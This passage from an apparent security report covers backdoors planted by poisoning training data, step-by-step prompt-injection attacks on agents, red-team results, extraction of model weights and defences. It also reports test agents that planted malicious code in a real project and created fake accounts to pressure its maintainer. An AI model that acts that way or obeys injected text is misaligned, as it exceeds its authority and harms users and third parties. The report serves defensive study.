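Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed the first two limits. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to produce a harmful command.

The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the text poisoned. When the trigger was something that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. When the trigger was a rare string in text that the agent read, those figures were 10.5% and 1.8%.

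A poisoned share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents here, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 result. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs that Hu and colleagues tried, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The number of documents did not determine success by itself either. With the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% success over 32 attempts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the larger one, which had read more text. These were single runs, and results varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence against the claim that a fixed number of documents is enough.

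Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that the success of a backdoor planted through fine-tuning depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In 161 runs, they tried to train an agent to secretly send out a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

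Clean training examples kept the misbehaviour largely confined to requests containing the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples therefore makes the backdoor easier to find.

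On another task, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that five poisoned examples gave 96% success in a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A defender can't assume that a large clean dataset will dilute an attack, but the number of examples an attacker needs varies widely with the intended behaviour and any later training.

### Medical misinformation

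False claims in training data differ from backdoors because they compete with accurate text on the same subject. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, to see how much it would take to make a model's answers harmful.

Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

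An increase of 4.8% is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, as one would expect if accurate text about vaccines counteracts the false text. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100. They assumed that the poisoned share matters, since their estimate uses 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training text. Souly and colleagues found that the share did not matter for backdoors. The two results could both be right, but the LLaMA 2 figure is an extrapolation.

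In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to statements that were identical except that the company names were swapped. The poison shifted the models towards the favoured company. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in a 65-million-parameter model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, however, larger models retained more of the planted behaviour, so model size alone does not predict whether poison will last.

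### Whether a backdoor degrades performance

Suppose one payment in 100 happens to end in 37 pence and one in 60 is made at 37 minutes past the hour. One ordinary payment in 6,000 then contains the fraud ring's trigger. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the backdoor affects about one ordinary payment in six million. A test on 100,000 payments would probably contain none of them, so the classifier's average error would look the same as before.

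The second measure looks only at fraudulent payments with the trigger, t:

error on triggered fraud = P(f(x + t) ≠ "fraud", given that x is fraudulent)

If the backdoor works reliably, the error rate on inputs containing the trigger is close to 100%. The average error can still be low because it weights each kind of input by how often it occurs, and the trigger is normally rare. But the fraud ring decides how often to use the trigger. If the ring includes it in every stolen-card payment, the bank can learn almost nothing about next month's losses from how often the trigger appeared in last month's data.

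For a security decision, error on triggered inputs is the better measure. An attacker can add the trigger to an input, so a working backdoor raises error under attack. A backdoor that causes wrong labels counts as a performance effect, because that category includes errors on chosen inputs. The vulnerability exists as soon as training ends, even though no incident occurs until the trigger appears.

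Some backdoors make a model output a command rather than a wrong prediction in the usual sense. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained did this when triggered but otherwise kept their ordinary ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. If an agent runs such a command on a user's machine, the effect is an unauthorised action, even though the attacker used poisoning.

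### Hidden loyalties

A planted behaviour can work without a fixed trigger. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes systematic political bias, backdoors and *secret loyalties*. A model with a secret loyalty advances someone's interests across many situations while appearing to operate normally.

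Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the easiest of these to detect, because it appears whenever evaluators ask about politics, while a backdoor can stay dormant through every test. They expect sophisticated loyalties to be the hardest to find, since a capable model could recognise a test and hide its aims. They thought current models lacked the necessary abilities but might soon acquire them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with less ambitious, narrow secret loyalties, which it places between fixed-trigger backdoors and general loyalties.

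The access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. Anyone who can publish text online can try to poison the initial training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator poisoned the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories in 2025, and users could then bypass its safeguards. Post-training data are mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think it unclear whether poisoned web text could give a model a sophisticated loyalty, because the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it.

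Loyalties are also harder to classify as performance effects. Suppose a model scores suppliers' bids and adds two points out of 100 to every bid from one company. If that company's bid is really worth 70 and a rival's 80, the ranking stays correct. If they are worth 79 and 80, the wrong bid wins, but a reviewer could reasonably defend either choice. The bias shows only over many decisions, or when someone swaps the names on identical bids and the scores change. It counts as a small regression error if the bids have correct scores, but the formulas for error don't apply if they have none.

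### Provenance, filtering and robust training

*Provenance* records show where each piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone changed afterwards. Developers can also store a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes for both training data and finished models, since an attacker might replace a model's weights with a poisoned version. These records can expose later tampering and help investigators trace bad data, but they can't show that the data were trustworthy when collected. For example, a false comment on a real website has a genuine address and date. There is little measured evidence of how many attacks such records would stop.

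Filtering has better figures. Graf and colleagues estimated what would happen to text planted in website comments, using stored copies of pages so that they didn't have to post anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

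To get 250 comments into the training data, an attacker would need to try about 186,000 random pages and post on the roughly 6,300 that have comment sections, which is feasible with automation. However, the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 backdoor study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

The filters in that experiment look for low-quality text rather than attacks. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical filter that catches 99.9% of poison. The attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, but for a model that learns from 100 trillion tokens, the poison would still be only 0.00029% of the text. In the comment example, the filter would raise the number of posts from 6,300 to 6.3 million, a serious obstacle for a small group. Such a filter would also have to keep clean text, because if it wrongly discarded 1% of the corpus,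 the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

Real filters may do much worse against an attacker who disguises the poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting the training text with another model removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, presumably because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

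Robust training limits how much any one example can influence the model, as the median and the cap do. These methods work best against extreme values and offer less protection against a backdoor whose examples look ordinary individually, like the fraud ring's purchases. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, the backdoor with the naturally occurring trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last.

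Developers can also check what the finished model does. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established biomedical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines an agent's actions before they run. It caught every malicious action in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, though all the malicious actions were copies of a single attack. Standard benchmarks did not expose the backdoor, but sampling the model's outputs with more randomness than usual did, as did comparing its weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way.

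## Unauthorised actions

A backdoored agent that runs a harmful command on someone's computer has done more than make a wrong prediction. Whether the command was also unauthorised depends on a rule outside the model. *Authorisation* is a rule saying which person may do what to which resource. The imaginary bank could write its rule as a list of permitted combinations, A:

- (customer, read, her own account);
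- (customer, send, a letter to the bank);
- (refund clerk, approve, a refund of up to £200).

The bank forbids anything that is not on the list. An action is unauthorised when the person who causes it lacks permission, even if the software that performs it has permission. If person p causes software s to perform operation o on resource r, the action is unauthorised when

(p, o, r) is not in A, even if (s, o, r) is in A

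The customer who got a refund by hiding an instruction in a letter meets this condition. The agent could pay refunds, but the customer had no authority to approve them.

Reading data can also be an unauthorised action. If the agent shows one customer another customer's balance, the action is unauthorised even though no money has moved. It isn't extraction in this report's sense, because the balance is not information about the model.

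### The confused deputy

Suppose many people at a university share one large computer, which has a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run. The compiler records each use in a billing file, so the operators have given it permission to write to that file. Users can tell the compiler where to save a list of errors in their code. One user, who cannot change the billing file directly, gives its name as the location. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the error list replaces everyone's bills.

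Security engineers call the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The compiler had one permission from the operators for billing and another from the user for saving errors, but it kept no record of which one applied to each write. A programmer can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions to open any file the user names. This works because the file name enters the program at one known place.

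*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. An agent may have legitimate access to files and tools while a stranger's text influences how it uses them, so the stranger doesn't have to steal a password or break into a tool.

Language models are especially prone to this because instructions and data reach them in the same stream of text. The bank's agent receives the developers' instructions, the customer's message and the attached letter as one sequence of tokens. Its model then computes

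P(next token | instructions, message, letter)

Any earlier token can influence the next one. Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give priority to their own instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow a command in the letter, but nothing in the calculation reduces that likelihood to zero. The bank's developers can't write a check inside the model that always applies, as the compiler's programmer could do for a file name.

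### From an email to a tool call

Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker types the text into the system himself and *indirect* when it arrives in content that the system reads. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests from September 2026, gives an email as its example of an indirect attack. In a typical agent, such an attack would proceed as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email containing hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages to go to an outside address.
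2. The user asks the agent to summarise her inbox.
3. The model outputs a request to the email tool. The surrounding software runs it and adds the contents of the inbox, including the hidden text, to the model's input.
4. If the attack works, the model's next output is not a summary but a second tool request, which forwards the messages.
5. The software checks that the request has the right format and that the user's account can send email. Both are true, so the messages go out.

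The software in step 5 checks the last column of the table below, but the attack is unauthorised because of the second column.

| Operation | Attacker | User | Agent, using the user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a message in the user's inbox | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the user's inbox | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send email from the user's account | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

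Anthropic points out that an attacker does not have to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

In SQL injection, text that a visitor types runs as a database command. The standard defence is a parameterised query. To look up a customer by surname, for example, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database then compares whatever the visitor typed with the stored surnames and never interprets it as part of the command.

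The NCSC's David C explained the agency's warning against comparing the two attacks in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that the comparison leads engineers to expect a similar remedy for language models. Filters, special training and labels on untrusted text are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't have, so he called language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

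If this argument is right, some defences are weaker than they look. A filter that blocks known attack phrases fails because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. David C also warned against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. His historical comparison with SQL injection is less reassuring than it sounds, because those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them. They peaked so late because developers had built the weakness into many websites before good defaults existed.

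The argument applies to current language models, and a future design might process instructions and data separately. Even with current models, a successful injection need not do damage, because the software around the model is ordinary code and can reject a tool request whatever the model outputs. The NCSC's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, written by Martin R in August 2023, had already proposed a layer of fixed rules to block damaging actions. David C agrees, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can reach, and not to use a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

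Suppose the bank's payment software limits each refund the agent issues to £20 and sends it only to the card that made the purchase. A customer who hides an instruction in a letter can then gain at most £20 from it. The limit must also apply to her total refunds, or 100 letters would bring her £2,000. These rules work equally well whether the model resists 99% of injections or none. They help less when the agent's task needs broad powers, such as managing someone's entire inbox.

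### A travel agent with too many permissions

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a test of an agent without those limits. Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees create agents without writing code. They stored invented customer names and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The agent could create reservations, retrieve them by number and update them, and the researchers gave it written instructions restricting its behaviour.

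The agent at first refused to list its tools, but listed them after the researchers reworded the request as a prompt injection. They then asked for several reservations by number. The retrieval tool was meant to show a customer one booking at a time, but the agent used it repeatedly and returned other customers' card details. Finally, they told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. Its permission to update reservations included the price field, so it made the change.

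A prompt that Tenable describes as straightforward was enough to steal the card details. The tool accepted any reservation number without checking whose reservation it was, and an ordinary web page with the same fault would have leaked the same data. The free trip is closer to the confused deputy problem. A customer was entitled to change her travel dates, but the agent had permission to change the whole record, and nothing limited it to the fields she could change.

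The test shows that written instructions are a poor substitute for permissions, but it can't show how common these faults are because it covered only one agent, which the testers configured themselves. Tenable recommends splitting sensitive data into separate stores, restricting updates to particular fields and monitoring what agents do. If the update tool had been unable to write to the price field, the agent could not have made the trip free, however the request was worded.

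### How often attacks succeed

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public red-teaming competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and none of the 22 models resisted every attack.

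About one attempt in 29 succeeded, but that rate is not the chance that an ordinary agent will fail. Participants could win prizes for succeeding, saw at once whether an attempt had worked, and could try again. A real attacker may get fewer tries, but can also stop after one success.

Newer models do much better against attacks from such competitions. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, which hosted the 2025 competition, tested models with 1,804 indirect attacks across 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because the models may not have had the same safeguards. A rate of 0.1% can still matter, since at that rate a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes would,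 on average, compromise one of them.

Fixed collections of attacks also make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too well on common robustness tests for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to find new attacks. Anthropic used automated attackers that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios themselves, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. For browsing, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked against an older model. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

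| Setting | Successful attempts without added safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios broken at least once with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the first three rows and ten at each in the last. The safeguards were detectors that look for injected instructions in tool results and, for browsing, a second check that blocks dangerous tool requests. Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but repeated attempts could still succeed in 36 of 40 scenarios.

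The 56.87% figure combines results from two models, and it is the relevant one for someone using Anthropic's product. When a request looks like hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in that test came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed none of the injections. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the injections in the other requests, because the product sent it only the requests that looked harmless.

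In OpenAI's figures, indirect attacks succeed more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August 2026. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives defence rates of 99.99% and 97.13%, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. One plausible reason is that an agent has to use the content of an email or web page to do its job, but can refuse a user who tries to override its rules.

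These percentages aren't comparable between the two companies, because each used its own attackers and scenarios. Progress within one company is easier to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

### Least privilege and human confirmation

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. For an agent, the right set can change during a task. David C passes on a suggestion from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If several people wrote the text, the natural extension is to keep only the permissions they all share:

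agent's permissions = permissions of author 1 ∩ permissions of author 2 ∩ …

When the agent starts to summarise an inbox, it has processed only the user's request, so it can fetch her emails. Once it has read a stranger's message, it can do only what the stranger could do. It can still show the user a summary, because the stranger was free to write to her, but it can no longer forward her other messages.

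The rule also blocks useful work. If the user asks the agent to read a supplier's invoice and pay it, the agent loses access to the payment system as soon as it opens the invoice. The user must then pay the invoice herself or approve an exception.

Software can handle exceptions through human confirmation, pausing before an important action to ask the user to approve it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list this as a defence for high-impact decisions. The software must write the question itself and describe the actual tool request. If the model writes the question, an attacker who controls the model's output can describe a transfer of 400 messages as the last step of a summary.

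Asking users to confirm an agent's actions is most useful when it is done rarely. If an agent asks its user to approve 50 actions a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the first malicious request would arrive after about 200 days, when the user may no longer be reading them. Limiting confirmation to payments, deletions and messages to new addresses would reduce the number of requests and give the user more reason to read each one.

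### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of decisions about which actions to take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps and tools needed. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but can't use tools or change the program.

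If the user asks for a summary of her inbox, the program fetches the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and displays the result. The program contains no step that sends email. An instruction hidden in one of the emails might spoil the summary, but it can't add such a step.

The case is harder when the request itself involves sending something, such as a report to the address in Anna's latest email. The program now includes a sending step, and the quarantined model supplies the address. An attacker who can tamper with the email might replace Anna's address with his own without altering the sequence of steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL deals with this through the software that runs the program, which records where each piece of data came from and applies a security policy before every tool request. For example, a policy could forbid sending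 a confidential report to an address that came from an email rather than from the user.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that the CaMeL defence stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and reports much better security than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools in advance, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. According to the paper, this loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

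How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the task. An agent can easily plan a summary or a calendar entry before reading any untrusted text. But if a user tells her agent to do whatever her manager's latest email asks, the privileged model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains. Letting it read the email would restore the weakness the design removes. Someone also has to write the policies, and if a bank forgets to restrict refunds, recording where the data came from doesn't protect it.

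CaMeL controls actions but does not ensure that answers are true. An injected passage could still make the quarantined model report that a payment is due next month instead of tomorrow. If the user then pays late, the harm comes from degraded performance, since no unauthorised action occurred.

### Forbidden text

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has told or trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Whether the model's response is an unauthorised action depends on whether producing text counts as an action.

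There is a reasonable case for counting jailbreaks as unauthorised actions. A provider's terms limit what customers may obtain from the model, so a customer who obtains forbidden instructions has used the service in a way the provider did not permit. Martin R included offensive text among the results of prompt injection, alongside leaks of confidential information and effects on connected systems. If the category excluded jailbreaks altogether, one of the most common attacks on chatbots would not clearly fit any of the three effects.

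When a customer gets harmful text from a model she has permission to use, the text doesn't change any records or open anyone else's data. The main danger is what she does with it later. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists prohibited information and prohibited actions as separate kinds of failure, and NIST has a separate category for misuse. The remedies also differ. Removing an agent's payment tool prevents it from making payments, but no similar permission controls whether it writes a harmful paragraph.

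The authorisation rule is a workable test for this category. Text that reveals another customer's balance clearly belongs here, because it gives the reader access to a resource the rule protects. Text that gives forbidden general knowledge belongs here only if the provider's terms of use count as part of the rule. The agencies' wording allows that reading but does not require it, so anyone counting incidents should state which reading they used.

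Text also becomes an action when other software executes it. Martin R describes MathGPT, a system that turned mathematical questions into code and ran it. A security researcher used prompt injection to gain access to the machine hosting MathGPT, and extracted a secret key before disclosing the attack. The model produced only text, but the attack worked because other software ran that text without checking it.

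### Attackers who are not users

A strict reading of "users" would exclude a stranger who sends a malicious email, although the effect is the same. The NCSC's descriptions of prompt injection have changed in this respect. In 2023 Martin R defined it as something a user does, but by 2025 David C was describing attackers with no direct access to the system, such as a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will read.

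A definition based on the person who causes an action covers both situations, provided that "causes" refers to the person whose text specified the action. The messages would have stayed private if the attacker had not sent his email or if the user had not asked for a summary, but only the attacker is responsible for the forwarding, because he asked for the messages. His permissions are therefore the ones to check. The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the victim did not have to do anything.

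The test is harder to apply when a user's instruction is vague. For example, a user might tell an agent to deal with her email as it thinks best, and a genuine supplier might email her to request payment. The supplier specified the payment, but the user invited the agent to act on such requests. The payment is authorised if she had authority to pay and meant to delegate it. Paying a criminal's false invoice would be unauthorised, because her instruction didn't extend to people who had no claim on her money.

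### Actions within the victim's permissions

In the email attack, the agent uses the user's account and does only what she could do herself, so an ordinary access-control system would permit every step. The access log would record her forwarding her own messages.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues observe that an attacker may not need to cross an authorisation boundary, because he can use an interface that the system deliberately exposes. They therefore propose counting a security test as successful if an attacker can make the AI system act against one of its operational objectives, even if no account, server or database is compromised. In their example, an assistant that sorts security alerts reads planted text and downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it.

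Their criterion is broader than authorisation. It would also cover a misleading summary if accurate summaries were among the system's objectives. That makes it useful for planning tests, but it doesn't separate unauthorised actions from wrong predictions, which a classification by effect has to do.

The authorisation rule can handle these cases if it is applied to the attacker instead of the account. The attacker had no permission to read the user's messages or set the severity of an alert, so both results are unauthorised, whatever the log shows. An injection that makes an agent open a public web page might not be unauthorised, because the attacker could have opened the page without the agent. In practice, it is difficult to find out whose text led to the action. A log of tool requests alone doesn't show this, which is one reason David C recommends recording the model's full input and output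 where possible. He adds that failed tool requests can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. No one had injected an instruction, and the agent's only task was to complete a cyber security evaluation.

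The agent may have taken the project for part of the exercise, but a replay of the July test weakens this explanation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The explanation may better fit four other incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

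Models from more than one company have shown this behaviour. The UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also attacked targets outside its task, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The tests ran entirely in simulation with the model's cyber safeguards off, so they measure what the model attempted, not how often it would succeed in normal use.

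No one's text specified the attack on the software project, so we cannot apply the test from the email example, which depends on the permissions of the person who wrote such text. The sensible default is to check the permissions of the person or organisation that set the agent to work. The institute had no permission to plant malicious code in someone else's project, so it could not give its agent that permission. The action was therefore unauthorised, but the incident was not an attack on the AI system and falls outside the agencies' list, which covers behaviour that attackers cause.

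The same weakness can still be a vulnerability, as with mud on a stop sign, because someone who wanted to damage the project could give a similar agent a similar task and let it overstep. The choice of defence also depends on what went wrong. A detector for injected instructions would have found nothing in the July test, because there were none. Restricting the agent's network access to the machines in the exercise would have kept it away from the project, whether the idea came from an attacker or the model's own output.

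## Extraction of information about a model and its training data

Extraction may leave no evidence except a log of ordinary-looking queries, whereas an agent that plants code in someone else's project leaves the code itself. When the fraud ring copied the imaginary bank's classifier, the bank lost only the classifier's secrecy. An attacker can extract five kinds of protected information.

| What the attacker learns | Example at the bank |
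|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The fraud classifier's parameters and the way its computations fit together |
| A working copy of the behaviour | Another model that blocks nearly the same payments |
| Training records | Whether one customer's payment was in the training set, or the contents of the record |
| Facts about the training set as a whole | The share of past payments that were fraudulent |
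| Hidden instructions | The text that tells the customer-service agent when to offer a refund |

An attacker can get information about a model or its training data by stealing files. A dishonest employee who copies the weights gets every parameter exactly. Ordinary security measures, such as access controls and encryption, defend against this kind of theft. An attacker can also extract information through normal queries, though this usually yields an approximation. Access controls don't stop these queries because every customer is allowed to make them.

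*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes attackers who extract information about a model by measuring its timing, memory use or power consumption. These attackers share a computer with the model or own the device it runs on. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic signals. Such attacks matter most for models built into products, because the customer has physical access to the hardware.

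### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a model computes y = 3 + 2a − b. An attacker knows only that the formula has the form y = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b, and sends three queries:

- (0, 0) returns 3, so w₀ = 3;
- (1, 0) returns 5, so w₁ = 5 − 3 = 2;
- (0, 1) returns 2, so w₂ = 2 − 3 = −1.

He now has every parameter and can calculate the model's output for any other input himself. A linear model with n inputs has n + 1 parameters, so extracting them takes n + 1 queries. Extracting the bank's cheque model, which uses 1,000 measurements, would take 1,001 queries if the bank returned exact scores.

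Returning a probability instead of a score often makes no difference to the attacker. Many classifiers turn a linear score s into a probability p with a fixed formula, which the attacker can reverse using s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Returning only a label, "forged" or "genuine", helps more because each answer then carries at most one bit of information. The attacker has to search for the boundary between the labels by taking an input of each kind and repeatedly halving the gap between them. Ten queries locate one point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original gap. The attacker needs about 1,000 such points for the cheque model, so the attack takes roughly 10,000 queries instead of 1,001.

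In large neural networks, different parameters can produce identical outputs. The same is true of tiny networks. One that computes 3 × max(0, 2x) gives the same output for every x as one that computes 6 × max(0, x), so no number of queries can show whether the parameters are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1. Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction is impossible, partly for this reason, so an attacker must instead look for a network that behaves identically. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This hardness result concerns the worst case, and researchers have solved for the weights of some small networks algebraically.

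A model's size also makes its parameters harder to extract. A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion unknowns, so an attacker who got 1,000 useful numbers from every query would still need at least 100 million queries.

In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that part of a large model can be much easier to recover than the whole. Their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last step of the computation. There the model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

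scores = W · h

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but d may be only one or two thousand. If d were 2, every list of scores, however long, would be a mixture of the same two lists, so once an attacker had collected two different lists, later ones would add nothing new. The number of lists needed to reach that point is d, the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

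Researchers recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full final layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack needed an interface that exposed detailed information about token probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation.

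### Training a copy

An attacker who can't solve for a model's parameters can train a copy on the original model's answers. Khaled and colleagues measure the copy's success by its *accuracy*, which is how often it is right, and its *fidelity*, which is how often it agrees with the original. Suppose a bank's fraud classifier is right on 90 of 100 payments. A copy that is also right on 90 but makes its ten mistakes on different payments has 90% accuracy and 80% fidelity, because the two models disagree on 20 payments. An attacker who wants to sell a rival product needs accuracy, while one who wants to rehearse an evasion attack needs fidelity, because he must know which frauds the bank's model will miss.

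Defending a model against evasion can make it easier to copy. Khaled and colleagues copied image classifiers trained with and without adversarial training. Copies of the adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of the others, with less than three-quarters of the queries. They also inherited some of the resistance to altered images. A developer concerned about both evasion and extraction should therefore test for extraction again after hardening a model, though the experiments covered only vision.

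For language models, the usual copying method is *distillation*, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjust the student's parameters, φ, to make those answers likely:

choose φ to minimise the average of −log P(teacher's answer | prompt; φ)

The student never receives the teacher's weights and can have a different architecture. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

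### The copying campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the laboratories had bought it from resellers who ran networks of false accounts. It based the attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

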